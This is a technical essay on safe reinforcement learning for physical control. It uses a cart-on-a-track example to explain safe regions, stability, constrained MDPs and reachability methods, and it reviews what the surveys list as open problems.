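# Safe reinforcement learning within a safe region of state space, and the unsolved problem of stabilising there

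## The problem and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and changes its behaviour to increase the total score. When the program drives a physical machine, such as a robot arm, a drone or a car, the behaviour it learns is a controller, which is a rule that turns measurements into motor commands.

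García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters, during learning, after it, or both. A stricter version of the problem requires the machine never to leave a set of permitted states and to come to rest at a chosen target. Researchers have well-developed methods for keeping a learning machine within the permitted states. They have solved only special cases of the problem of also making the learned controller settle at the target, despite disturbances and without leaving the permitted states on the way.

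### A cart on a track

Picture a cart on a straight track that runs one metre to either side of its midpoint. Two numbers describe the cart completely, its position $p$ and its velocity $v$, and together they form the *state*, $x = (p, v)$. A motor accelerates the cart by $u$, which can take any value between −1 and 1 m/s². This $u$ is the *action*. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state, and for the cart they are Newton's law:

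$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = u + d, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

A dot marks a rate of change. The extra term $d$ is a *disturbance*, such as a slight slope, a draught, or friction that the designer left out of the model. Its size is at most $\bar d < 1$, so the motor can always overpower it. The position must stay between −1 and 1 m, and the target is to be at rest at the midpoint, $p = v = 0$.

Engineers call this system a double integrator. It is about the simplest machine with inertia and a common test case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one with a much harsher disturbance, up to 2 against a motor limit of 3.

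A computer acts in steps, so it is convenient to write $x_k$ for the state at step $k$ and the dynamics as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k).$$

The steps can be short, and the flight controller of a small drone typically takes around 200 per second (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state, $u_k = \pi(x_k)$. Because it uses a fresh measurement at every step, a policy can correct for an unforeseen push, unlike a list of actions fixed in advance.

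Reinforcement learning and control theory write the dynamics of such systems differently, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes. In reinforcement learning, the next state is usually drawn at random from a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid x, u)$. In control theory, it is a deterministic function of state and action plus an outside disturbance. The first form suits statements about averages. Worst-case statements such as "never leave the track" are easier to make in the second, provided the disturbance has a known bound.

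### Improving a policy by trial

The score for a single step is the *reward*, $r_k$. For the cart a natural choice is $r = -(p^2 + v^2)$, which is zero at the target and negative everywhere else. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected *return*,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k\right],$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward one hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and at 200 steps per second one hundred steps are half a second. A crash five seconds away hardly registers in the return at all, unless the designer moves $\gamma$ much closer to 1.

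A computer can find the best policy without any trials if the designer knows the dynamics and there are few states. Let $Q^\pi(x,u)$ be the return from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. *Policy iteration* computes $Q^\pi$ for the current policy, replaces the action in each state with the one that has the highest $Q^\pi$, and repeats. This ends at an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions. It becomes impractical with many state variables because the number of states grows exponentially. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells for the cart, which has two state variables, and $10^{24}$ for a machine with twelve.

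Reinforcement learning algorithms approximate the same two operations using data. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, one neural network, the actor, is the policy. Another, the critic, estimates $Q^\pi$ from recorded experience, and the algorithm shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can gather experience, using a simulated cart that must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The program learns $Q$ directly, and with some probability it takes a random action instead of the best one known so far, since otherwise it might never discover a better one. The trained policy swings the pole up fast and keeps it balanced. During training, though, performance is erratic and at times gets worse, and an attempt ends whenever the cart runs off its stretch of track. Such failures are harmless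 in a simulator but can break real hardware, and García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of the actions they try.

### Staying inside

Leave disturbances aside for a moment, so that $d = 0$. The *allowed set* $\mathcal{A}$ contains the states that the requirement permits, which for the cart are all those on the track:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(p, v) : |p| \le 1\}.$$

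The cart may be in the allowed set now and still be unable to stay there. Suppose it is at $p = 0.9$ m and moving outwards at 1 m/s. At full braking it needs half a metre to stop, but it has only a tenth of a metre left, so no action can keep it on the track. Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that some states satisfy every constraint and yet make a later violation unavoidable, so safety has to be defined by a smaller set of states.

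That smaller set is the *safe region* $\mathcal{S}$, a part of the allowed set from which some available action always keeps the system in that part. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the available actions,

$$\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{A}, \qquad \text{and for every } x \in \mathcal{S} \text{ there is a } u \in \mathcal{U} \text{ with } f(x, u, 0) \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Control theorists call such a set control invariant. The definition promises only that a suitable action exists. Whether a given policy takes it is a separate matter, and *forward invariance* is the name for the case where it does. A set is forward invariant under a policy if the system, once in the set, never leaves it:

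$$x_0 \in \mathcal{S} \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for all } k \ge 0, \quad \text{with } u_k = \pi(x_k).$$

Forward invariance can keep the cart safe without bringing it to rest. For example, if the motor acts like a spring, with $u = -p$, and responds so quickly that the time steps hardly matter, then $p^2 + v^2$ stays constant, because its rate of change is $2pv + 2v(-p) = 0$. A cart that starts with $p^2 + v^2 \le 1$ therefore stays in that disc, never leaves the track and never needs more than the motor can supply. But it swings back and forth across the midpoint indefinitely, so the policy is safe but useless for parking the cart.

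### Settling at the target

What the spring policy lacks is *asymptotic stability*: a system that starts near the target $x^*$ stays near it and converges to it. One inequality expresses both halves,

$$\|x_k - x^*\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - x^*\|, k) \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0 \text{ and all } x_0 \text{ close enough to } x^*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ measures distance and $\beta$ is a function that shrinks to zero as the starting distance does, and also as $k$ grows. Take $\beta(s, k) = 2s \cdot 0.99^k$. A start at distance 0.1 then never leads further away than 0.2, and the bound halves about every 69 steps.

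Convergence is not enough by itself, because a system can move far from the target before settling there, and on a track with ends that could mean a crash. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a classical counterexample by Vinograd, in which every trajectory ends at the target but some that begin arbitrarily close to it make a large excursion first.

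Passing through the target is an even weaker requirement. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) illustrates this with a double integrator that has the same action limit as the cart here, where the goal is to reach position 1 at any speed. The controller that minimises the time to first arrival overshoots the goal and enters a repeating orbit through it, while the controller built to stabilise arrives later but stays there.

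Adding friction to the spring policy cures the endless swinging. With $u = -p - v$ the quantity $p^2 + v^2$ changes at the rate $-2v^2$, so it can only fall or, for an instant, stand still. (A function that certifies stability by falling in this way is a Lyapunov function.) On the disc of radius 0.7 the policy never demands more than the motor can supply, and from every state in that disc the cart comes to rest at the midpoint. The disc therefore belongs to the policy's *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the policy brings the system to the target:

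$$\mathcal{R}_\pi = \{x_0 : \|x_k - x^*\| \to 0 \text{ as } k \to \infty, \text{ with } u_k = \pi(x_k)\}.$$

A region of attraction depends on the policy as well as the machine. It may be much smaller than the safe region, and it may extend outside the allowed set, because its definition allows routes that leave that set on the way to the target.

### When something pushes back

A property is *robust* if it survives every disturbance up to the stated bound. For safety this means that the action chosen in each state of $\mathcal{S}$ must lead back into $\mathcal{S}$ whatever $d$ turns out to be. For settling, the usual formal version is input-to-state stability, which Schoellig and colleagues give as

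$$\|x_k - x^*\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - x^*\|, k) + \rho\Big(\sup_{j<k} \|d_j\|\Big).$$

The first term is the same as before and decays. The second, where $\rho$ is a function that increases from zero, is an error that lasts as long as the pushes do and is small if they are small.

Both cart policies perform worse once the disturbance $d$ is included again. Under the spring policy, a push that always points in the direction of travel adds to the swing on every pass, so even a weak one eventually drives the cart off the end of the track. This policy is therefore safe only without disturbances. The policy with friction does better, but a steady push of 0.1 m/s² makes the cart come to rest at $p = 0.1$ m instead of at the midpoint. The disc of radius 0.7 is also no longer forward invariant, because $p^2 + v^2$ rises for a while when the cart moves slowly and the push is in the same direction and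 larger in magnitude than $v$. A designer has to account for the disturbance when choosing the region.

Part of the residual error is unavoidable. A controller that acts once per step cannot cancel a push it has not yet measured, so no policy can hold the cart at exactly $p = v = 0$ under changing disturbances. The target therefore has to be a small set $\mathcal{T}$ around that point, large enough for some policy to keep the cart in it.

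### The task in one formula

With $\mathcal{D}$ for the possible disturbances, the full task is to find a policy $\pi$, with actions in $\mathcal{U}$, such that

$$\forall x_0 \in \mathcal{S},\; \forall d_0, d_1, \ldots \in \mathcal{D}: \quad x_k \in \mathcal{S} \;\text{ for all } k \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \operatorname{dist}(x_k, \mathcal{T}) \to 0 \text{ as } k \to \infty.$$

The policy must keep the system in the safe region and make it converge to the target $\mathcal{T}$ from every starting state in that region, under any disturbance within the bound. To stabilise the system in the full sense, the policy must also keep it near $\mathcal{T}$ when it starts near $\mathcal{T}$, which rules out excursions of Vinograd's kind. The same policy must work for every allowed disturbance, because the designer chooses it before knowing which disturbances will occur. Chenevert and colleagues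 therefore treat the disturbance as an adversary's move, reasoning that a policy that succeeds against the worst case also succeeds against anything milder.

The formula requires $\mathcal{S}$ to be forward invariant under $\pi$ and to lie within the region of attraction of the same $\pi$, two properties that people often establish separately. A tiny $\mathcal{S}$ can satisfy it trivially, so the practical aim is a policy for which $\mathcal{S}$ is large. There are limits to how large $\mathcal{S}$ can be. If the cart's track had a forbidden stretch between 0.4 and 0.5 m, a cart parked at 0.7 m could stay safe forever but never reach the midpoint, so $\mathcal{S}$ could not include that state.

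Several versions of this task have been studied under different names. In So and Fan's stabilise-avoid problem, the system must converge to a goal set from as many starting states as possible, but the dynamics contain no disturbance. The reach-avoid-stay problem of Chenevert and colleagues includes the disturbance, and the system must enter a target set and remain there, but it need not settle at any point inside. Meng and colleagues define stability with a safety guarantee under bounded perturbations, which is closest to the formula above, but their theory is for known systems and involves no learning.

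### How two fields came to share the problem

Control theorists approached the problem by seeking guarantees. They start with a model of the machine, usually from physics, and prove that a controller stabilises it. In the 1960s they began to build adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves during operation when the machine is not fully known or changes. Vernade and colleagues mention early trials on high-performance aircraft and industrial plants. The drawback of this approach is that it depends on the model. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that robust methods, which prepare for the worst case throughout, usually perform poorly because they are so cautious.

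Reinforcement learning developed in computer science during the 1980s from work on neural networks and animal learning, and soon adopted the mathematics of step-by-step optimisation that also underlies optimal control. Researchers worked in simulators, where a program can fail millions of times, and judged a method by its score on shared benchmark tasks. Control engineers expected a proof, and would often give up some performance to get one. These differences still affect what each field's methods can guarantee. Model-free reinforcement learning learns without a model of the dynamics, and an overview of learning-based control by Schoellig and colleagues lists its guarantees about the controlled system's behaviour as "none intrinsic".

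Perkins and colleagues were the first to use Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, according to Kushwaha and Biron's *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). They designed several controllers by Lyapunov methods and let the learning algorithm decide only when to switch between them. Any pattern of switching was safe, so the algorithm could explore freely. Interest widened once learned policies began to move from simulators to robots. Brunke and colleagues report that the safe reinforcement learning literature grew from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years, and since 2016 the main annual conference on control has held 30 invited sessions on learning-based control. Much of that work relaxes the formula above, often by allowing a small probability of leaving the region or a limited average cost for doing so.

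## Stating what the policy must do

How much safety is lost by relaxing a requirement depends on its exact wording, because a policy can satisfy one version and badly violate another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Some limit an average over many runs, others limit the chance that a run goes wrong, and the strictest apply the limit to every step of every run.

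### A budget for the average run

Roughly half of the methods that Wachi and colleagues list follow the same recipe. Each step has a cost $c(x,u) \ge 0$ as well as a reward, and the learner maximises the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget $B$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B,$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c(x_k,u_k)\Big].$$

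A problem of this form is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the cart, the natural cost is 1 for each step off the track and 0 for each step on it, so $B$ limits the expected time outside the allowed set.

That expected time can be small even when some runs fail badly. Suppose the disturbances are random, and the cart stays on the track in 99 runs out of 100. In the remaining run it goes off the end and stays off for 50 steps. Without discounting, the expected cost is $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$. The policy is well within a budget of 1, even though it crashes the cart in about one run out of every hundred.

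Discounting makes matters worse. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy under which the cart leaves the track at step 500 of every run and never returns. Its expected cost is

$$\sum_{k=500}^{\infty} 0.99^k = \frac{0.99^{500}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 0.66.$$

This policy also meets the budget of 1, but at 200 steps per second it always drives the cart off the track after two and a half seconds. A budget of 0.1 still allows a policy that does the same one second later. García and Fernández criticise constrained criteria in general, saying that the right threshold is hard to choose and that the criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

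In theory, a budget of zero would solve this, because costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that the cart stays on the track with probability one. In practice, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) report in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the standard algorithms keep violating the constraint even with a budget of zero. One diagnosis they cite attributes much of this to badly chosen cost functions, and an automatic search did find cost functions that led to agents with no violations after training. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) also warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a bound of zero or below can ruin the reward.

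### A limit on the chance, or on every step

A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a run of $H$ steps:

$$\Pr\big(x_k \notin \mathcal{A} \text{ for some } k \le H\big) \le \delta.$$

How long the cart stays outside the safe region no longer matters. The policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the requirement with $\delta = 0.01$ but not with $\delta = 0.001$. The policy that always leaves the region at step 500 fails for every $\delta$ below 1.

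Such constraints are hard to optimise directly, and a common way round the difficulty is to replace the probability with an expected count, as Wachi and colleagues explain. Any run that leaves the allowed set spends at least one step outside, so

$$\Pr\big(x_k \notin \mathcal{A} \text{ for some } k \le H\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of steps with } x_k \notin \mathcal{A}\big].$$

A learner that keeps the expected count below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of a bad run below 1 per cent. This constraint is cautious, and would reject the policy with the rare 50-step crash, which has an expected count of 0.5 but a failure chance of 0.01. The guarantee holds only without discounting, since the cart that always leaves at step 700 has a discounted count of 0.09 but a failure chance of 1.

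Some formulations attach the probability to each step separately, which gives a much weaker guarantee than it seems to. At 200 steps per second, a minute contains 12,000 steps, so a 99.9 per cent chance of being on the track at each step still allows an average of 12 steps off it per minute. To guarantee a whole minute on the track with 99 per cent probability by the counting argument above, the designer would have to keep the chance of failure at each step below about one in a million.

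The strictest choice is a limit that must hold at every step, with no averaging and no permitted chance of violation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may release a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Releasing glasses safely on average is not enough. Some authors require the limit to hold with probability one, which ignores disturbances of probability zero and depends on having the right probability model. The formula in the previous section requires the limit to hold for every disturbance within the bound, however unlikely.

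Brunke and colleagues arrange these options in three levels of safety. Level III guarantees that the constraint holds, level II guarantees that it holds with a stated probability, and level I only encourages it, through a penalty or a cap on expected cost. CMDPs belong to level I.

In the literature, stricter requirements go with stronger guarantees but also with stronger assumptions. Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods that learn by live interaction under an expected-cost budget. Twelve have no safety guarantee, and only one has a guarantee that covers training. Of the eight methods they list for a fixed limit at every step, seven have a guarantee that covers training. The difference comes mostly from prior knowledge. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods with guarantees rely on things like exact equations of motion, a perfect simulator, or a known limit on how sharply the dynamics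 can vary, and the methods that scale to complicated machines usually give up the guarantee.

A requirement must also specify when in training it starts to apply. Some methods aim for a policy that is safe when training ends, while others require every intermediate policy to be safe too. Zhao and colleagues call the weaker version "asymptotic safety". The term refers to what happens as training proceeds and is unrelated to asymptotic stability, which concerns how the machine behaves over time under one fixed policy.

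### How learners keep to a budget

Most CMDP algorithms turn the constraint into a price. They form the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - B\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and alternate between two updates. With $\lambda$ fixed, maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, which is much of the reason why CMDPs are popular. Then the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the policy is over budget and lowers it if there is budget to spare.

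A made-up example with two policies shows the effect. The bold policy has a return of −10 and a cost of 2, the cautious one has a return of −14 and a cost of 0, and the budget is 1. The learner prefers the bold policy when the Lagrange multiplier on cost is below 2 and the cautious one when it is above 2, so the multiplier hovers around 2 and the learner switches back and forth. The best solution to the CMDP is to choose between the two policies by a fair coin toss. This has an expected cost of exactly 1, but half of the runs follow the bold policy and incur twice the budget. Gu and colleagues mention this kind of instability, and learning rates that are hard to tune, as practical weaknesses of the approach. The multiplier also starts to rise only when the learner is already over budget, so the method inherently involves violations during training.

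*Trust-region* methods try to avoid overshooting by limiting how much the policy changes in one update. The best known is Constrained Policy Optimization, by Achiam and colleagues (2017). It rests on a bound, which Gu and colleagues reproduce, for the extra cost of a new policy $\pi'$ over the current policy $\pi$:

$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[A_c^\pi(x,u) + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\, D(\pi' \| \pi)[x]\right].$$

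The expectation is over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new policy takes there. $A_c^\pi(x,u)$ is the extra expected cost of taking action $u$ once in state $x$ before returning to the old policy, and the algorithm can estimate it from runs it already has. The other term is a safety margin, in which $D$ measures how differently the two policies choose actions in a state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average extra cost of the new policy's actions in any state.

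The margin is large when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its coefficient is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2 = 19{,}800$, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a policy change of 0.001 adds about 0.2 to the bound, a fifth of a budget of 1. The practical algorithm approximates the exact bound, so Brunke and colleagues describe the result as near constraint satisfaction at each update. The bound also applies only to expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still leave the allowed set in some runs.

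The name of a third approach invites confusion here. Chow and colleagues (2018) call their method a Lyapunov approach, and in control theory a Lyapunov function is what proves that a system settles. Their function $W$ does a different job. In the summary by Kushwaha and Biron it has to satisfy a one-step inequality and a starting condition, which without discounting are

$$W(x_k) \ge c(x_k) + \mathbb{E}\big[W(x_{k+1})\big], \qquad W(x_0) \le B, \qquad W \ge 0.$$

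Applying the inequality over and over gives

$$B \ge W(x_0) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} c(x_k)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[W(x_K)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} c(x_k)\Big]$$

for every $K$. $W$ is the budget still available in each state. Its use is that it turns a limit on a whole run into a condition on single steps, which the learner can check as it chooses actions. The learner must start from a policy that already meets the budget, as Brunke and colleagues point out. In follow-up work the same group extended the method to continuous actions by replacing each unsuitable action with a nearby one that meets a linear approximation of the condition, and Zhao and colleagues note that the approximation error weakens any guarantee for individual steps.

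Meeting these three conditions does not guarantee that the state converges. Under the spring policy of the previous section, the cost is zero at every step, so $W = 0$ satisfies all three with a budget of zero, but the cart never settles. A Lyapunov function that proves convergence must be positive everywhere except at the target, and it must keep decreasing.

The inequality could prove convergence if $c$ measured distance from the target, say $c = p^2 + v^2$. With a finite budget and no discounting, the sum of the squared distances would then be finite with probability one, which forces the distance to zero. But this only works if the disturbances die away. Under a persistent disturbance the cart never quite reaches the target, so the sum grows without limit and exceeds any finite budget.

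"Convergence" can also mean that the policy stops changing from one training update to the next. Brunke and colleagues call stability and convergence of the learning algorithm necessary but not sufficient for a stable policy. A learner can converge to a policy that never brings the machine to rest.

### Safe, or well rewarded, and still not settled

The spring policy $u = -p$ passes every safety test described so far. If the cart starts at rest at $p = 0.8$ m, with no disturbance, $(p, v)$ moves around a circle of radius 0.8 forever. The expected cost and the chance of failure are both zero, and the cart meets the limit at every step. A stricter safety constraint cannot rule this policy out.

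A safe machine can also come to rest in the wrong place. Suppose a learner always chooses $u = +1$, full thrust to the right, and a safety filter (a component that changes the learner's action when it would lead out of the safe region) brakes the cart at the last possible moment. Starting at rest at the midpoint, the cart reaches $p = 0.5$ m after one second, moving at 1 m/s. It needs exactly the remaining half metre to stop, so the filter applies full braking, and a second later the cart is at rest at the end of the track. The learner still chooses full thrust, but the filter reduces it to zero, so the cart stays there. A state away from the target where the controlled system stays at rest is an *undesired equilibrium*.

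The reward $-(p^2+v^2)$ would penalise both outcomes. The circling cart scores −0.64 per step and the cart at the end of the track −1, against 0 at the target. With discounting, however, a good optimiser can still produce a policy that does not settle, even on a system with one state variable, a perfect model and no disturbance.

Let the dynamics be $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$, with the target at $x = 0$. Left alone, the state doubles at every step. Let the cost of a step, which is the negative of its reward, be $x^2 + u^2$. If the starting state doubles, the best actions double too and the total cost quadruples, so the lowest possible discounted cost from $x$ has the form $Px^2$ for some number $P$. The best action minimises the cost of acting now plus the discounted cost of what follows,

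$$u^2 + \gamma P\,(2x+u)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{2\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}\,x, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad x_{k+1} = \frac{2}{1+\gamma P}\,x_k.$$

The state shrinks only if $\gamma P > 1$. To find $P$, put the best action back into the total cost, which gives $P = 1 + 4\gamma P/(1+\gamma P)$. With $s = \gamma P$ this becomes

$$s^2 + (1 - 5\gamma)\,s - \gamma = 0.$$

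At the borderline, $s = 1$, the equation becomes $2 - 6\gamma = 0$, so $\gamma = 1/3$. Since $s$ increases with $\gamma$, the optimal policy is unstable for every discount factor below one third.

At $\gamma = 0.2$ the solution is $s = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.447$, and the state grows by a factor of 1.38 per step. The discounted cost is still finite, at about $2.24\,x_0^2$, because the discount shrinks later costs faster than the growing state increases them. Any policy of the form $u = -Kx$ that brings the state to zero costs more than $2.5\,x_0^2$. Better training makes the instability problem worse, because a perfect learner is certain to find the unstable policy.

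A discount factor of one third is much lower than those used to train robots, but the threshold depends on the length of a step. If a controller acts on the continuous system $\dot x = 2x + u$ 200 times a second, one step is approximately $x_{k+1} = 1.01x_k + 0.005u_k$. With the same cost, the same derivation gives a threshold of 0.988. At $\gamma = 0.98$, which seems high, the optimal policy still lets the state nearly triple every second.

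There is a simple test for whether discounting does this kind of harm. Let $V(x)$ be the discounted cost of following a policy from $x$, and $\ell(x)$ the cost of the present step. By definition $V(x_k) = \ell(x_k) + \gamma V(x_{k+1})$, and rearranging gives

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,V(x_k) - \ell(x_k)}{\gamma}.$$

So $V$ falls along the route whenever the current cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)V$, and if that holds everywhere except at the target, $V$ can serve as a Lyapunov function. This is easy to check with an exact model, but a learned critic only approximates $V$, and mostly in states visited during training. Kushwaha and Biron list the lack of general conditions for using the value function as a Lyapunov function among the gaps in the theory.

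### What "settling" can mean

Wachi and colleagues compare formulations for runs of fixed length. These extend to endless runs, but none includes a condition on where the state ends up. A designer who wants the machine to settle has to add such a condition, and there are at least three candidates.

Asymptotic stability, as defined in the previous section, is most demanding when the target is a single point. A control Lyapunov function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and some action can always make it decrease. Kushwaha and Biron state the condition on its rate of change as "at most zero". The circling cart meets that condition with $p^2 + v^2$, whose rate of change is exactly zero, but the cart never converges to the target. Proving convergence requires a strict decrease, or a further argument that the state cannot stay where the decrease stops.

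With persistent disturbances, convergence to a small neighbourhood is usually the best that any policy can achieve. Add a disturbance of at most 0.1 to the system above and let the policy be $u = -1.5x$, so that $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + d_k$. Then

$$|x_k| \le 0.5^k\,|x_0| + 0.2.$$

The state converges to the band within 0.2 of the target and never leaves once inside. The more aggressive policy $u = -2x$ cancels the whole state in one step, leaving only the latest disturbance, which narrows the band to 0.1. No policy can narrow it further, so it is the smallest sensible target set $\mathcal{T}$ for the system.

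The third candidate suits the random dynamics of reinforcement learning. *Stability with probability one* requires the state to converge in all runs except a set of probability zero. It permits large excursions before the state converges, despite sounding almost as strong as the deterministic version. Consider a controlled system in which each step multiplies the state by either 3 or 1/4, with equal probability. Over a long run the two factors occur about equally often, so a typical pair of steps multiplies the state by 3/4, and the state converges to zero with probability one. Yet the average over all runs grows by a factor of 1.625 per step, because of a few runs with many threes. If the allowed set is $|x| \le 1$ and the state starts at 0.5, half of all runs leave the set on the first step.

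Unbounded noise causes a different problem. If $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ is independent Gaussian noise, the state keeps fluctuating around the target and eventually leaves any bounded region with probability one. At 200 steps per second, the state would take tens of millions of years on average to leave $|x| \le 1$ if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only a second or two if the standard deviation is 0.3. A designer can specify that the state never leaves the region only by assuming a bound on the disturbance. Otherwise, the specification must give a finite running time and the probability of staying inside for that long.

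### What the surveys call open

Surveys of safe reinforcement learning mostly list the parts of the combined problem separately. In 2015 the discussion was mainly about risk. García and Fernández name as open issues finding risk measures that apply to any task, combining the detection of immediate and long-term risk, and building models that let a learner predict the consequences of an action before taking it. All of these could help keep a machine safe, but none concerns bringing it to rest at a target.

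Later surveys refined the safety constraint. Liu and colleagues (2021), whose classification Gu and colleagues summarise, divide constraints into cumulative and instantaneous ones. Cumulative constraints limit a discounted total, an average per step, or the probability of exceeding a total, while instantaneous constraints apply at each step. A requirement to converge does not fit either category. Gu and colleagues write that how to guarantee safety rigorously during exploration "still remains open". They also say that "training safety or stability" may need more rigorous investigation, which is closer to a convergence requirement, but they do not specify a target or a region in which the machine should settle.

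The survey by Zhao and colleagues ends with three challenges: the reliance on prior knowledge of the dynamics, the loss of reward caused by safety measures, and the lack of "asymptotic safety" guarantees for policies without a separate safety layer. The last challenge concerns constraint violations after training, not stability, so a policy that sends the cart round its circle forever would fully meet it without ever stabilising the cart.

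Brunke and colleagues treat stability as a safety constraint, alongside limits on states and actions. They review learning-based robust controllers, some of which improve their model from data while guaranteeing stability with high probability. One such controller has flown on a quadrotor, but they write that these methods "do not account for state and input constraints". Reinforcement learning usually has the opposite problem, since it includes the constraints but doesn't guarantee that the system will settle. Other methods certify a neural-network controller as stable by limiting how sharply its output can change, but they say the extension of these methods to more generic robots "remains to be explored".

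The closest statement of the combined problem is in Kushwaha and Biron's review, revised in 2026. Its abstract says that reinforcement learning guarantees neither the stability of the controlled system nor constraint satisfaction. For methods that pursue both, the first open problem it lists is that enforcing a falling Lyapunov function and a safe region at the same time "can create infeasible QPs". A QP, or quadratic program, is the small optimisation problem that many of these controllers solve at each step to choose an action. If it is infeasible, no available action meets both conditions. The review adds that the solutions can be overcautious, especially near the boundary of the region.

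In the same list, Kushwaha and Biron write that it is "still an open problem" to determine when a function learned from sampled data remains a valid proof, despite approximation errors and states unlike those in the training data. They also list robustness to disturbances and unmodelled dynamics as a challenge for the whole field. The three entries together cover most of what makes the task in the previous section hard. The review does not combine them into one requirement, that a single learned policy bring the machine to its target from every state of a large safe region under every disturbance within the bound. The claim that this requirement is unsolved is therefore an inference from the separate gaps, and whether it holds depends on what the existing methods can prove.

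## Finding a region the system can always stay in

Methods for keeping a learning machine safe usually start from a precomputed safe region $\mathcal{S}$. The allowed set cannot be used as $\mathcal{S}$, because it limits the cart's position but not its speed. Finding the missing speed limit takes a few lines of algebra for the cart, but finding the equivalent limits for a drone can take hours of computing, and the answer may still be wrong.

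### Room to stop

Leave out disturbances again, so that $d = 0$, and suppose the cart is moving right at speed $v$. Full braking, $u = -1$, stops it after $v$ seconds and $v^2/2$ metres, and no other action stops it in a shorter distance. The cart can therefore stay on the track exactly when

$$p + \frac{v^2}{2} \le 1.$$

At $p = 0.5$ m there is half a metre of track left, so the top safe speed is 1 m/s. At 1.2 m/s the cart needs 0.72 m to stop. It is still on the track, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will run off the end in about half a second at about 0.66 m/s.

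A cart moving left needs $-p + v^2/2 \le 1$, by symmetry. The largest safe region is therefore

$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{(p,v) : |p| \le 1,\;\; p + \tfrac{v^2}{2} \le 1 \text{ if } v \ge 0,\;\; -p + \tfrac{v^2}{2} \le 1 \text{ if } v \le 0\Big\}.$$

On the region's curved right-hand edge, $p + v^2/2$ changes at the rate $v + vu = v(1+u)$, which is zero under full braking and positive under every other action. A cart on the edge must therefore brake fully to stay safe, and it moves along the curve until it stops at the end of the track. In the interior, any action is safe for at least a moment, so a learner can experiment there.

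For each speed $v$ between 0 and 2 m/s, the safe positions run from $-1$ to $1 - v^2/2$. Counting both directions of travel, the area of the region in the position-velocity plane is

$$2\int_0^2 \Big(2 - \frac{v^2}{2}\Big)\,dv = \frac{16}{3} \approx 5.33.$$

Above 2 m/s no position is safe, because the cart needs more than the whole length of the track to stop. The part of the allowed set with speeds up to 2 m/s has area 8, so a third of it consists of states from which the cart is bound to leave the track.

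### A game against the worst disturbance

Few machines have a simple formula for their stopping distance. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe region for general dynamics, including disturbances. It starts from a margin $\ell(x)$ that is non-negative in the allowed set and negative outside it. For the cart, $\ell = 1 - |p|$, the distance to the nearer end of the track. The method then treats control as a game in which the controller tries to maximise the smallest margin along the route and the disturbance tries to minimise it. The value function $V(x)$ is the smallest margin along the route from $x$ when both play perfectly. *GUARDIAN* (2026) defines the largest safe region as the set where $V(x) \ge 0$.

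For the cart without disturbances, and moving right,

$$V(p,v) = \min\Big(1 - |p|,\; 1 - p - \frac{v^2}{2}\Big).$$

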